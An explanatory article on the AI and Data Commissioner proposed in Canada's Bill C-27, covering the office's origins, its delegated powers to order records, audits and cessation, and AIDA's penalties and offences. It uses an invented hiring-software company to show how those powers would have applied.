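# Canada's AI and Data Commissioner as drafted in Bill C-27 (June 2022)

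## What was the AI and Data Commissioner, and where did the idea come from?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner was a proposed Canadian federal official who would have helped a cabinet minister enforce a new law on artificial intelligence (AI). The proposal was part of Bill C-27, which François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. The office was never created. The bill passed second reading, the vote on its general principle, in April 2023. It was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's page tracking the bill, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*.

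The AI and Data Commissioner would have been less independent than the title suggests. The Commissioner would have been a civil servant in the Minister's own department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), with whatever powers the Minister chose to delegate. The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, is an agent of Parliament, an independent officer who reports to Parliament and not to a minister. *The New Federal Data Commissioner* (2021), by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, notes that Canadian commissioners vary widely: some can investigate, adjudicate and impose sanctions, while others perform one narrow function.

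Bill C-27 took its short title from the Digital Charter, a set of ten principles the government published in 2019, and would have enacted three statutes. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the existing private-sector privacy rules and let the Privacy Commissioner issue orders. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals of the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose privacy penalties. A company in dispute with the AI and Data Commissioner could not have used this tribunal. The third statute, in Part 3 of the bill, was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA. The Government of Canada's *New laws to strengthen Canadians’ privacy protection and trust* (2022), the news release for the bill's tabling, presented all three as a single package.

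### What AIDA would have covered

AIDA would have applied only to private-sector activity in international or interprovincial trade and commerce. It would have regulated designing or developing an AI system, making one available for use, managing its operation, and processing or supplying data about human activities for those purposes. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), the Library of Parliament's guide to the bill, also lists the exclusions. AIDA would not have applied to federal government institutions, or to products, services or activities under the "direction or control" of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment. Regulations could have exempted other federal or provincial bodies.

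AIDA would have covered a firm that sold a hiring tool across provincial borders, but not a federal department that ran a similar tool itself. The words "direction or control" also seem to exempt a private contractor's system if the military directed the work.

The Commissioner would have enforced the duties in sections 6 to 12. Several of these duties fell on the "person responsible" for an AI system, meaning anyone who designs, develops, makes available or manages the operation of one in interprovincial or international trade.

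| Section | Who would have had the duty | What the duty was |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Anyone using or supplying anonymized data in a regulated activity | Establish measures on how to anonymize the data and how to use or manage it afterwards |
| 7 | The person responsible for any AI system | Assess whether it is a high-impact system |
| 8 | The person responsible for a high-impact system | Establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output |
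| 9 | The person responsible for a high-impact system | Monitor compliance with the mitigation measures and whether they work |
| 10 | Anyone carrying out a regulated activity | Keep general records of these measures and of the reasons behind the section 7 assessment |
| 11 | Whoever makes a high-impact system available or manages its operation | Publish a plain-language description of the system, its uses, its outputs and the mitigation measures |
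| 12 | The person responsible for a high-impact system | Notify the Minister as soon as feasible if use causes, or is likely to cause, material harm |

The bill defined "harm" narrowly, as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Damage to a community or institution did not count as harm. "Biased output" meant content, or a decision, recommendation or prediction, that treated a person adversely and without justification on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act. The definition excluded output whose purpose and effect were to reduce a disadvantage that a group suffered on one of those grounds.

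The 2022 text defined a "high-impact" system as one that meets criteria set out in regulations, which the Governor in Council, the federal cabinet acting formally, would make. Four of the seven duties applied only to these systems. Elizabeth May, a Green MP, objected in the Commons that the definition was circular and that no regulations yet existed. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked, in a speech reproduced on openparliament.ca. Cabinet would also have decided what counted as "material harm" under section 12 and the day or days on which AIDA came into force. Until cabinet made those decisions, a Commissioner would have had very little to enforce.

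### The wording of section 33

Part 1 of AIDA (sections 5 to 37) gave its enforcement powers to "the Minister". Under section 31 the Governor in Council could have chosen which minister that was; otherwise it would have been the Minister of Industry, which was the statutory title of Champagne's post. Section 33, which had only two subsections in the 2022 text, let the Minister share the work. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the section's wording together with the changes that the Minister put forward in November 2023.

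Subsection 33(1) provided that the Minister "may designate" an official as Commissioner. "May" imposes no duty, so the post could legally have stayed empty for years. Enforcement would not have lapsed, because the powers already belonged to the Minister. Short summaries of the bill tended to omit that the designation was optional. The law firm Blakes, for example, listed the establishment of a new Commissioner among the things AIDA would do.

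The Commissioner had to be "a senior official of the department over which the Minister presides". An academic or a retired judge would have had to join the department before taking the post. If cabinet had assigned AIDA to another minister, the Commissioner would have come from that minister's department. The subsection set no qualifications beyond seniority, whereas at least three members of the proposed privacy tribunal needed experience in information and privacy law.

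The Commissioner's role was "to assist the Minister in the administration and enforcement of this Part", meaning Part 1. The role did not cover the general criminal offences in Part 2, such as knowingly releasing a system that is likely to cause serious injury and then causes it.

Under subsection 33(2), the Minister "may delegate to the Commissioner any power, duty or function" that Part 1 conferred on the Minister, except the power to make regulations under section 37. Without a delegation, the Commissioner would have had a duty to assist the Minister but no authority over any company. The Minister could have delegated nearly everything or a single function, and nothing in the subsection prevented the Minister from taking a power back later. By contrast, the privacy statute in the same bill would have directly given the Privacy Commissioner the power to issue orders.

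The Minister could have delegated to the Commissioner the power to make orders under sections 13 to 18 and the task of receiving harm notices under section 12. The Minister could also have delegated the functions in section 32, which were public education, recommendations and reports on compliance, and guidelines. The Commissioner could then have published guidance on how companies should assess their systems.

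The Commissioner would have had no formal say in regulations, but might well have advised on them, as senior officials do. The Minister personally would have made the regulations under section 37, which covered such things as which records companies must keep and what their public descriptions must contain. The Governor in Council would have decided the larger questions under section 36. Scassa (2023) notes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that these included the meaning of "high-impact system", the method for assessing whether a system is one, and the qualifications of auditors. The Minister could not have delegated these section 36 powers because the bill did not give them to the Minister.

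The 2022 text gave the Commissioner no fixed term, no protection from removal, no separate budget and no duty to report to Parliament. The rest of the bill was more detailed, which makes these omissions harder to dismiss as ordinary brevity. Tribunal members would have served terms of up to five years, and the Governor in Council could have removed them only for cause. The Privacy Commissioner would have tabled a yearly report on the new privacy statute in both houses of Parliament. Charland and colleagues add that Philippe Dufresne, who became Privacy Commissioner a week after the bill's introduction, received a seven-year term. An AI and Data Commissioner would have kept the designation only as long as the Minister wished, and any job security the person had as a public servant would presumably not have extended to that role. The missing budget is perhaps the least significant omission,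 since the tribunal's provisions named no sum either, but it implies that the office would have relied on the department's money and staff.

AIDA would also have let the Minister designate individuals as analysts for the administration and enforcement of Part 1 (section 34) and set up an advisory committee (section 35). Analysts could have received information that the Minister had obtained from companies, but only for enforcement purposes and under a duty of confidentiality. Committee members would have received pay and expenses, and the Minister could have published the committee's advice but would not have had to. Appointing analysts or a committee was optional, as was designating a Commissioner, so a minister could have complied with AIDA without doing any of the three.

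The bill's preamble, which called for "an agile regulatory framework", may partly explain why the drafters chose this form. According to Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, AIDA pursued that aim by leaving core terms to regulations and by keeping oversight within the Minister's office instead of giving it to a new or existing regulator. But in her view, agile regulation properly means regulators who work flexibly and learn from data, and moving provisions from a statute into regulations does not produce such regulators.

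### The Data Commissioner proposal of 2019 to 2021

The idea of a federal data commissioner was older than AIDA. On 13 December 2019, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau sent a mandate letter, which sets a minister's priorities, to Navdeep Bains, Champagne's predecessor as innovation minister (Office of the Prime Minister, 2019). Trudeau asked Bains to create regulations for large digital companies that would better protect personal data and encourage competition. A "newly created Data Commissioner" would oversee them. Trudeau separately asked for stronger powers for the Privacy Commissioner, so the new post was evidently meant as an addition. The letter mentioned AI only as a tool for better government.

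The federal budget of 19 April 2021 proposed $17.6 million over five years for a Data Commissioner, and $3.4 million a year after that. In the budget passage quoted by Sookman (2021), in *Budget 2021 data and intellectual property*, the Commissioner "would inform government and business approaches to data-driven issues", with the aim of protecting personal data and encouraging innovation. This sounds more like an adviser than the overseer described in 2019. Sookman, a technology lawyer, observed that the budget left open whether the role would overlap with the Privacy Commissioner's.

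AI had meanwhile become central to the justification for a Data Commissioner. The budget gave the example of an algorithm that American hospitals used to predict which patients would need extra care. It heavily favoured white patients over Black patients, although race was not one of its variables, because it relied on past healthcare costs, which correlated with race. According to the budget, the Data Commissioner's work on harmful uses of data was expected to benefit historically disadvantaged groups in particular.

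The sums were small for a regulator. McCarthy Tétrault compared them with the annual budgets of the Privacy Commissioner (over $40 million), the Canadian Human Rights Commission (over $25 million) and the Information Commissioner (over $10 million). On those figures, the Data Commissioner's permanent funding would have been less than a tenth of the Privacy Commissioner's. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2021* (2021) also proposed $185 million over five years to help commercialize Canadian AI research, more than ten times the Data Commissioner's planned funding over the same period.

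Fourteen months after that budget, Bill C-27 proposed an AI and Data Commissioner, who would police biased output, among other matters. Any claim that this post grew out of the earlier Data Commissioner is a guess, with little to support it beyond their resemblance. Charland and colleagues trace the bill's background through the Digital Charter and years of calls for privacy reform, and do not mention the Data Commissioner there. The 2019 post was also meant for large digital companies and their handling of personal data, while AIDA applied to AI systems regardless of the firm's size. It is unclear whether the 2021 money would have paid for the 2022 office.

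AIDA arrived with little warning. Parliament had already seen versions of the two privacy statutes in Bill C-11, which the government introduced in November 2020 and died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, but AIDA had no earlier version. There was little sign of it in Champagne's mandate letter of December 2021, whose only specific reference to AI concerned standards, international coordination and support for innovation and research. Scassa writes that AIDA "came as a surprise to many", with no public discussion or consultation beforehand. She contrasts this with the privacy statute then in force, which Parliament built around a model code developed in consultation with many interested parties.

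Champagne gave a different impression when he opened the second-reading debate on 4 November 2022. He told the House that after the earlier privacy bill, many people had urged the government to recognize the growing role of algorithms, and stakeholders had drawn attention to the spread of AI systems. That may explain why the government wanted a law on AI, but it was not consultation on this one, because nobody outside government had seen section 33 and so could not have commented on it. A senior official at ISED, the department that would have housed the Commissioner, told parliamentarians that his team was responsible for the drafting, together with the Department of Justice, and that ministers and cabinet had set the objectives (openparliament.ca).

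## What could the Commissioner have ordered a company to do?

AIDA gave the Minister the power to make orders, so the Commissioner could have ordered a company to do something only if the Minister had delegated that power under section 33. With a full delegation, the Commissioner could have made six kinds of order, under sections 13 to 18 of the 2022 text. Charland and colleagues summarize these sections, and Austin and colleagues reproduce most of their wording.

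| Section | When the Commissioner could have made the order | Who would have received it | What it could have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | At any time | Anyone carrying out a regulated activity | Hand over the general records kept under subsection 10(1) |
| 14 | On reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or produce biased output | Anyone who had to keep additional records under subsection 10(2) | Hand over the additional records on that system |
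| 15 | On reasonable grounds to believe that a person had contravened any of sections 6 to 12, or an order under section 13 or 14 | That person | Conduct an audit of the possible contravention or hire an independent auditor, pay the cost and deliver the report |
| 16 | After an audit | The person audited | Carry out any measure specified in the order to address anything in the audit report |
| 17 | On reasonable grounds to believe that the use of a high-impact system gave rise to a serious risk of imminent harm | Anyone responsible for that system | Stop using the system or making it available |
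| 18 | At any time | Anyone to whom sections 6 to 12, 15 or 16 applied | Publish information related to those sections on a website, except confidential business information |

Canadian courts generally take "reasonable grounds to believe" to mean more than suspicion but less than proof on the balance of probabilities. The Commissioner would therefore have needed some evidence, but not proof, before acting under sections 14, 15 or 17.

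An invented company illustrates how the thresholds would have worked. It has C$600 million in annual worldwide revenue and sells employers across Canada a system that scores job applications and rejects the lowest scorers. The example assumes that future regulations would have classed such systems as high-impact. This is plausible because the European Union's draft AI law already listed employment systems as high-risk, according to *Comparison of key provisions in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Hearn and Young, 2022). Because the company designs the system and sells it across provincial borders, it is a "person responsible" and carries out a "regulated activity".

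### Obtaining records

Under section 13, the Commissioner could have ordered the hiring company to provide its general records as soon as it had a duty to keep them, even without suspecting a problem. These records would have described the company's measures "in general terms" and given its reasons for deciding whether the system was high-impact. The order would not have covered the program's code or individual applicants' scores.

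The company's reasons for its classification were probably the most useful part. Companies would have classified their own systems, and a company that decided its product was not high-impact would have assumed that most of the duties did not apply. The 2022 text did not let the Commissioner rule on the classification. But if the company's reasons ignored one of the criteria in the regulations, the Commissioner might have had reasonable grounds to believe that it had breached section 7, and could then have ordered an audit.

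Section 14 covered more detailed records and required some evidence of danger. Suppose a researcher sends the hiring system 2,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's first name, and the system rejects far more of those with women's names. The Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on sex, so this would be good evidence that the system could produce biased output. The Commissioner could then have demanded the records without first showing that the company had broken any rule.

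A system that favoured graduates of a few universities would have been a harder case. A person's university is not a prohibited ground of discrimination, but the definition of biased output also covered indirect discrimination, and the preference might disadvantage a protected group. Rejected applicants might also lose income, and "harm" included economic loss to an individual. Sookman (2023) points out that the definition of harm set no minimum, so even "any scintilla of harm" would count. On that reading, the Commissioner could have used section 14 against almost any high-impact hiring system. A complaint that the software was overpriced would still not have been enough, because the loss would fall on employers, and a corporate employer is not an individual.

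The regulations would have determined how much the Commissioner could learn. Subsection 10(2) required companies to keep additional records "in accordance with the regulations", which the Minister would have made. If the regulations had required companies to keep the results of bias tests, the Commissioner could have obtained them. If the regulations had required nothing beyond the general records, section 14 would have added very little to section 13.

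### Ordering an audit

An audit order required reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken a rule. Sections 8 and 9 required companies to have measures to reduce the risk of bias and to monitor whether those measures worked, but nothing in sections 6 to 12 prohibited biased output itself.

The researcher's results might still have justified an audit. A gap that an outsider could find with made-up applications suggests that the company had no adequate measures, or had not checked them. That inference would be weaker if the company's records showed that it tested for sex bias every month, had found the same gap and was correcting it. The company could then argue that it had met its duties even though its product was biased. The Commissioner could also have ordered an audit without any sign of bias, for example if the company had published no description of the system or had ignored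 a demand for records.

The Commissioner could have ordered the company to conduct an audit itself or to hire an independent auditor. Whoever conducted the audit would have needed qualifications set by regulation, and the company would have had to pay for it. The company would also have had to give an independent auditor all reasonable help and any records or other information the auditor specified. For the hiring company, an independent audit seems the natural choice, since its own staff had apparently missed the problem or not fixed it.

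The order covered only "the possible contravention". The researcher's results would not have justified a general audit of everything the company sold.

### Requiring changes

After an audit, section 16 would have let the Commissioner order a company to take specified measures to address "anything referred to in the audit report", without first establishing a contravention. If the auditor had found that the hiring system learned from one employer's past decisions, which favoured men, and that the company never tested the effect, the Commissioner could have ordered the company to retrain the system on other data, test it every three months and have a person review its rejections. The Commissioner could not have used this power to order changes to a different product that the report did not mention.

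It is less clear whether the Commissioner could have used section 16 to suspend the system until the company had fixed it. "Any measure" is broad enough to include a pause. But section 17 dealt specifically with stopping a system and set a much higher threshold, so the company could argue that the Commissioner could not use section 16 to avoid that threshold. The Minister's proposed amendments of November 2023 would have added an express power to order a halt where compliance was impossible, which suggests that the original wording left some doubt.

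### Stopping a system

Section 17 contained the strongest of the six powers. The Commissioner could have used it without an earlier audit, even against a company that had followed every rule. The order would also have been exempt from two provisions of the Statutory Instruments Act, which governs how federal regulations are examined and registered, presumably so that it could take effect quickly.

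Suppose the hiring system also checks safety certificates, and a fault causes it to approve crane operators whose certificates have expired. Several of them are due to start work on Monday. Using the system would create a serious risk of physical injury within days, so the Commissioner could have ordered the company to stop providing it. If the employers ran their own copies, the Commissioner might have needed separate orders against them, which would have been valid only if the employers also counted as persons responsible.

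Sections 8 and 14 referred to "harm or biased output", but section 17, which covered cessation orders, referred only to "harm", a separately defined term. Sookman quotes Scassa's argument that a judge might presume the difference to be deliberate. On this view, the researcher's 2,000 pairs could have led to a demand for records and perhaps an audit, but would not have justified a cessation order, however large the gap in rejections between men and women.

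The Commissioner could have replied that a woman denied a job because of the system loses wages, and that economic loss was a form of harm. The word "serious" described the risk, not the size of the loss, and a system that rejects applicants every day could cause another loss tomorrow. But many rejected applicants would not have got the job anyway, so their losses are uncertain. The argument would also make the words "biased output" almost redundant for hiring systems, and courts usually avoid readings that make words redundant. A cessation order based on bias alone would therefore have been open to strong challenge. The Commissioner's case would have been stronger with evidence that particular applicants were about to lose jobs they would otherwise have got.

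Scassa considered the omission of bias a defect. Sookman was less sure, because human rights bodies already had jurisdiction over discrimination and Parliament might have meant to leave such orders to them. He added that the bill did not explain how AIDA would fit with human rights law, so nobody could tell whether the gap was intentional. He proposed giving the Canadian Human Rights Commission sole authority over bias and discrimination, and adding AIDA's regulatory tools to the Canadian Human Rights Act.

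### Publication, compliance and the Federal Court

Section 18 let the Commissioner order a company to publish information about its duties, an audit or corrective measures. The hiring company might have had to post a summary of the audit and the changes it had made, which would have helped employers decide whether to keep the software.

The exception for confidential business information could have caused disputes. The definition, which Hearn and Young reproduce, had three conditions. First, the information had to be unavailable to the public. Second, the company had to have taken reasonable measures to keep it that way. Third, the information had to have actual or potential economic value because it was not public, and its disclosure had to cause the company a material financial loss or its competitors a material financial gain. Details of how the hiring system calculates its scores would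 probably qualify. The company might also claim protection for poor test results, arguing that publishing them would drive customers away. It would then have to show that the results had economic value because they were secret, not just that they were embarrassing.

Under section 19, anyone subject to an order would have had to comply with it. Section 20 allowed the Minister, or a Commissioner with the necessary delegation, to file a certified copy of any of the six orders in the Federal Court. Once filed, the order would have become an order of the court, without a hearing on whether it was justified. A company that still refused to obey could have faced contempt proceedings. Filing mattered because the offences in section 30 covered breaches of sections 6 to 12, obstruction and false information, but not disobeying an order in itself.

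Sookman objected that AIDA provided no right to appeal an order, and recommended allowing appeals on questions of law and on mixed questions of fact and law. The company could still have sought judicial review, in which the Federal Court can set aside unlawful or unreasonable decisions by federal officials. But judges do not normally decide the matter afresh on judicial review. If the Commissioner had reasonably preferred the researcher's evidence to the company's, a judge would usually have let the order stand, even if the judge would have weighed the evidence differently.

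### Sharing information and warning the public

Under sections 22 to 28, confidential business information would have kept that status after the Minister obtained it. The Minister would have had to take measures to protect it, but could have disclosed it to comply with a subpoena, warrant or court order. These rules imply that a company could not have refused a demand for records just because they contained trade secrets.

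Section 26 allowed disclosure to other regulators. The 2022 list included the Privacy Commissioner, the Canadian Human Rights Commission, the Commissioner of Competition and the federal telecommunications regulator. It also included provincial bodies with functions similar to those of the Privacy Commissioner or the Human Rights Commission, and cabinet could have added others. Sookman states that provincial human rights commissions were excluded, but paragraph 26(1)(e), as Austin and colleagues reproduce it, appears to cover them. This matters for hiring because provincial human rights law governs most private employers in Canada.

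The Commissioner could have disclosed information to another body only if there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone carrying out a regulated activity had broken, or was likely to break, a law which that body enforced. The information also had to be relevant to the body's work under that law. For example, the Commissioner could have sent the hiring company's audit report to a human rights commission if it contained evidence of unlawful discrimination by the company. If the evidence concerned only an employer, the Commissioner would first have had to establish that the employer was carrying out a regulated activity.

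Personal or confidential business information had stronger protection. The Minister could disclose it only if the recipient needed it to enforce its own law and agreed in writing to keep it confidential. The Minister did not have to tell the company about the disclosure, so the company might never have known. Sookman recommended requiring notice.

Section 27 also allowed the Minister, or a Commissioner acting under delegation, to publish information directly about any contravention of Part 1 if publication was in the public interest and meant to encourage compliance. The hiring company could have been named on a government website for failing to monitor its system. The section did not require a conviction or penalty first, so publicity would have been one of the quicker ways to put pressure on a company.

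Section 28 allowed publication without the company's consent or knowledge if the use of an AI system gave rise to a serious risk of imminent harm and publication was essential to prevent that harm. The Commissioner could have used it to warn building sites about the faulty certificate checks. A warning about biased rejections would have faced the same problem as a cessation order, because section 28 also referred only to "harm". Neither section allowed the publication of confidential business information, and section 28 also ruled out personal information.

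### Gaps in the investigative powers

The Commissioner would have had to investigate mostly from documents. Sections 13 to 28 of the 2022 text did not authorize the Commissioner to enter a company's premises, examine its computers or test its system directly. The Minister proposed such powers only in November 2023. The Commissioner could have sent trial applications to the hiring system from outside, as anyone could. To learn how the system worked internally, the Commissioner would have relied on the company's own records and a report by an auditor whom the company employed or paid. A qualified independent auditor might well have tested the system thoroughly, but the Commissioner could have ordered an audit only on reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken a rule.

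Those grounds might have been difficult to find, because AIDA set out no complaint process for the public. A rejected applicant could have written to the Commissioner, who could have used her letter as evidence but had no duty to investigate it or reply. None of the six orders would have compensated her. Charland and colleagues explain that under the privacy statute in the same bill, people could have reported suspected contraventions to the Privacy Commissioner in confidence, and employers could not have punished staff who did so in good faith. AIDA gave no equivalent protection to an engineer at the hiring company who knew about the bias.

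Section 12 required companies to report only "material harm", so the hiring company could have argued that it had no duty to report biased rejections. The information-sharing rules in section 26 were not much help either, because they covered disclosure by the Minister to other regulators but not the reverse. A human rights commission that had received fifty complaints about the software would have needed authority elsewhere in law to pass confidential details to the Minister.

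Finally, the power to stop a system applied only to high-impact systems. LEAF, a women's equality organization, criticized the bill's reliance on this category. Its *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes its September 2023 brief to the House of Commons industry committee, recommended that duties to mitigate harm not be limited to high-impact systems. If the regulations had left certificate-checking software out of the category, the Commissioner could not have ordered the company to withdraw it, even though the crane operators were due to start on Monday. The Commissioner could still have published a warning, since section 28 applied to any AI system, but the warning could have used only information obtained under Part 1.

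## What penalties and prosecutions stood behind the orders?

A company that broke AIDA could have faced an administrative monetary penalty under section 29 or prosecution, either for a regulatory offence under section 30 or for a general offence under section 38 or 39. The Commissioner could have imposed the administrative penalties if the regulations had allowed it. Prosecutors would have decided whether to bring charges, and courts would have set the fines.

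The bill, in the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), contains little about who would have investigated or prosecuted. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* gives a fuller account. ISED published this policy paper on 14 March 2023, according to BLG's *The AIDA companion document* (2023). The paper had no legal force, so some of what follows describes the government's intentions rather than rules.

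### Administrative monetary penalties

An administrative monetary penalty is a financial penalty that an official or tribunal can impose without a criminal trial. Section 29 made anyone who committed a "violation" liable to one, and stated that its purpose was to promote compliance "and not to punish". Cabinet would have decided nearly everything else by regulation, including:

- which breaches counted as violations, and whether a continuing breach counted as a new violation each day
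- which violations were minor, serious or very serious
- the size of the penalties and the factors to consider in setting them
- the procedure, the defences and any right of appeal

Scassa concludes that AIDA left most of the scheme's substance and procedure to regulations. Charland and colleagues call the penalties "significant", but that was a prediction, because section 29 contained no figures. The privacy statute in the same bill capped its administrative penalties at the greater of $10 million and 3% of global revenue, but AIDA set no cap on its own. A company could perhaps have argued that a ruinous penalty was a punishment and therefore went beyond what section 29 allowed.

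The 2022 text also did not settle whether the Commissioner would impose the penalties. Paragraph 29(4)(g) let cabinet decide who could exercise powers under the penalty scheme, or let the Minister designate those people. If the regulations had given the Minister the power to impose penalties, the Minister could probably have delegated it to the Commissioner under section 33. But cabinet could also have chosen a separate panel. Under the privacy statute, by contrast, the Privacy Commissioner would have recommended penalties and the new tribunal would have imposed them.

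According to the Government of Canada's companion document, "the regulator" could have imposed AIDA's penalties directly. That term most naturally means the Minister's department, and so probably the Commissioner. If so, the same official could have ordered an audit of the hiring company, read the report, found a violation and set the penalty.

ISED expected to spend at least two years on consultations and regulations after the bill passed, before AIDA came into force. For the first few years after that, the department would have concentrated on education and voluntary compliance, and the Commissioner would have begun with education and assistance only, taking on enforcement later. ISED planned to introduce penalties once companies and the regulatory framework had "sufficiently matured", and to use them for clear violations where other efforts had failed. Fasken's *A Roadmap for AI Regulation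 in Canada* (2023) pointed out that companies could not know what would count as a violation or how large the penalties would be until the regulations appeared.

### Regulatory offences

Section 30 created two offences. The first was breaching any of the duties in sections 6 to 12. The second, which applied only to those carrying out a regulated activity, was obstructing, or giving false or misleading information to, an independent auditor, the Minister or "anyone acting on behalf of the Minister". Section 30 did not mention the Commissioner, but a Commissioner using delegated powers would almost certainly have been acting on the Minister's behalf.

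The hiring company would have committed the offence of breaching a duty if it had never set up any measures against bias, and the offence of giving false information if it had sent the Commissioner invented test results. Section 30 protected only independent auditors, which left an odd gap. Lying to an in-house auditor would not have been an offence under that section, although sending the resulting false report to the Commissioner probably would have been an offence.

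The Commissioner could have gathered evidence of these offences through records and audits, but could not have decided to prosecute. According to the companion document, the Minister could only have referred a case to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada, which conducts federal prosecutions. However well prepared the file, prosecutors would have had to conclude that the case was in the public interest and then prove the offence beyond a reasonable doubt.

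A company could have avoided conviction by proving that it "exercised due diligence to prevent the commission of the offence". Prosecutors would have had to prove that the breach happened, but not that the company intended it. Canadian lawyers call this strict liability. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Quebec Court of Appeal clarifies the interpretation of provincial penal offences* contrasts it with absolute liability, under which due diligence is no defence.

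Suppose the hiring company paid a reputable laboratory to test its system every month and regularly checked the laboratory's work, but the laboratory secretly invented three months of results. The company would have had a good defence even though its monitoring had failed. Its defence would have been poor if it had only a written testing policy that nobody followed.

Section 30 would also have allowed a company to be convicted on proof that an employee or agent had committed the offence, even if prosecutors could not identify the person. If one of five engineers had altered test results before the company sent them to the Commissioner, prosecutors would not have needed to show which one. The company could have defended itself by establishing that the engineer acted without its knowledge or consent. This defence might have helped managers who avoided asking questions, but their ignorance could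 also have been evidence that the company had breached its duty to monitor under section 9.

ISED did not expect individual employees to be responsible for the obligations of a whole business. The companion document describes the offences as aimed at those "who had a responsibility to ensure that requirements were met". But Section 30 did not exempt employees, and it set separate fines for individuals.

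### The general offences

Part 2 of AIDA created three offences that required a guilty state of mind:

- **Using unlawfully obtained personal information (section 38).** This covered possessing or using personal information to design, develop, use or supply an AI system, while knowing or believing that it came from an offence. ISED's example was training a system on data from a breach.
- **Making a dangerous system available (paragraph 39(a)).** The person had to know that the system was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or be reckless about it. The system's use also had to cause such harm or damage.
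- **Making a system available to defraud the public (paragraph 39(b)).** The person also had to intend substantial economic loss to an individual, and the system's use had to cause that loss.

These offences were not limited to high-impact systems or to interprovincial or international trade. A hobbyist who knowingly trained a model on stolen medical records could have committed an offence under section 38, even if the model harmed nobody.

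Suppose an executive learns that the hiring system is approving crane operators with expired certificates, and keeps supplying it anyway. If one of those operators later seriously injures a co-worker, prosecutors could consider a charge under paragraph 39(a) as drafted. They would have to prove that the use of the system caused the injury, which might be difficult if the operator had also made a mistake. If nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, there is no offence under that paragraph, however reckless the executive was.

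These offences would rarely have applied to biased rejections. Paragraph 39(a) did not cover economic losses such as lost wages, and paragraph 39(b) required an intent to defraud. A rejected applicant might suffer serious psychological harm, but prosecutors would have had to prove that the company knew this was likely or was reckless about it.

The crimes in Part 2 lay outside the Commissioner's role. The companion document assigns investigations to law enforcement and prosecutions to the Public Prosecution Service. It also rules out using the Minister's regulatory powers to investigate these crimes. The Commissioner could not, for example, have ordered an audit to find out what an executive knew.

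It is less clear what the Minister could have done with an incriminating email found in a legitimate audit. Section 26 allowed the Minister to share information about breaches of "another Act", but Part 2 belonged to the same Act. The police could have sought a warrant, and section 24 allowed the Minister to disclose confidential business information to comply with one.

### The maximum fines

Prosecutors could have brought any of these charges by indictment, the procedure for more serious cases, or by summary conviction, which is simpler and carries lower maximum penalties. For companies, the maximum fine was the greater of a fixed sum and a percentage of gross global revenue. The table shows the maximum fines for the hiring company, with revenue of C$600 million, and for a smaller company with C$40 million.

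| Offence and procedure | Ceiling for a company | C$600 million company | C$40 million company | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 30, indictment | Greater of $10 million and 3% | $18 million | $10 million | Fine at the court's discretion |
| Section 30, summary conviction | Greater of $5 million and 2% | $12 million | $5 million | Fine of $50,000 |
| Sections 38 and 39, indictment | Greater of $25 million and 5% | $30 million | $25 million | Fine at the court's discretion, prison for five years less a day, or both |
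| Sections 38 and 39, summary conviction | Greater of $20 million and 4% | $24 million | $20 million | Fine of $100,000, prison for two years less a day, or both |

The fixed sums made the ceilings proportionally much higher for small companies. For the C$40 million company, 3% of revenue is $1.2 million, so the $10 million ceiling applies, a quarter of its annual revenue. The $25 million ceiling is more than 60%. For a section 30 offence prosecuted by indictment, 3% of revenue exceeds $10 million only when revenue is above about $333 million.

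These were maximums, and AIDA set no minimum fines. Canadian judges must consider how a sentence would affect an organization's economic viability and its employees' jobs, so a small company would have been unlikely to receive a fine near the maximum. ISED promised to take company size into account when designing administrative penalties, but section 30 set no lower maximum for small firms.

The revenue used was from the financial year before sentencing, not the year of the offence. A company with revenue of C$40 million when it broke the rules and C$600 million in the year before sentencing would have faced a maximum fine on indictment under section 30 of C$18 million instead of C$10 million.

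### Choosing between a penalty and a prosecution

If an act could be treated as either a violation or an offence, subsection 29(3) required the authorities to choose one. Suppose the Commissioner had the power to impose penalties and began proceedings against the hiring company for failing to monitor its system. Prosecutors could not then have charged the company over the same failure, even if emails later showed that its managers had known about it for a year. They could still have charged it with giving the Commissioner false test results, because that was a separate act.

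The rule could have given the Commissioner some indirect influence over prosecutions. The Minister and the Commissioner would have had no say in whether prosecutors brought a case, but they could have prevented one by starting penalty proceedings first. The 2022 text did not require them to consult prosecutors beforehand, although the regulations might have.

### Defying an order

Defying an order was not in itself an offence under AIDA, because subsection 30(1) did not list section 19, the duty to obey orders. Scassa describes penalties and prosecution as the next steps if the Minister's orders did not resolve a problem. That is correct if the company was also breaching one of its underlying duties. For instance, if the hiring company had refused an order to test for bias, prosecutors could have charged it with breaching section 8 or 9.

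The companion document gives a similar example: a firm that refuses to meet a "regulatory obligation" even after receiving an order. The wording of section 30 does not support the view that defying an order was itself an offence, though the example could be read that way. The order would have helped show that the firm knew about the problem, which would have weakened any due diligence defence.

The obstruction offence might have covered some refusals. A court could well have found that a company obstructed the Commissioner by withholding records after a valid demand, because the Commissioner could not then examine them. Obstruction is harder to argue when a company ignored an order to retrain its system or stop supplying it. Prosecutors could argue that the company was frustrating the Minister's powers. The company could reply that the Minister had already exercised the power by making the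 order, and that Parliament would have listed section 19 in subsection 30(1) if it had wanted to punish disobedience.

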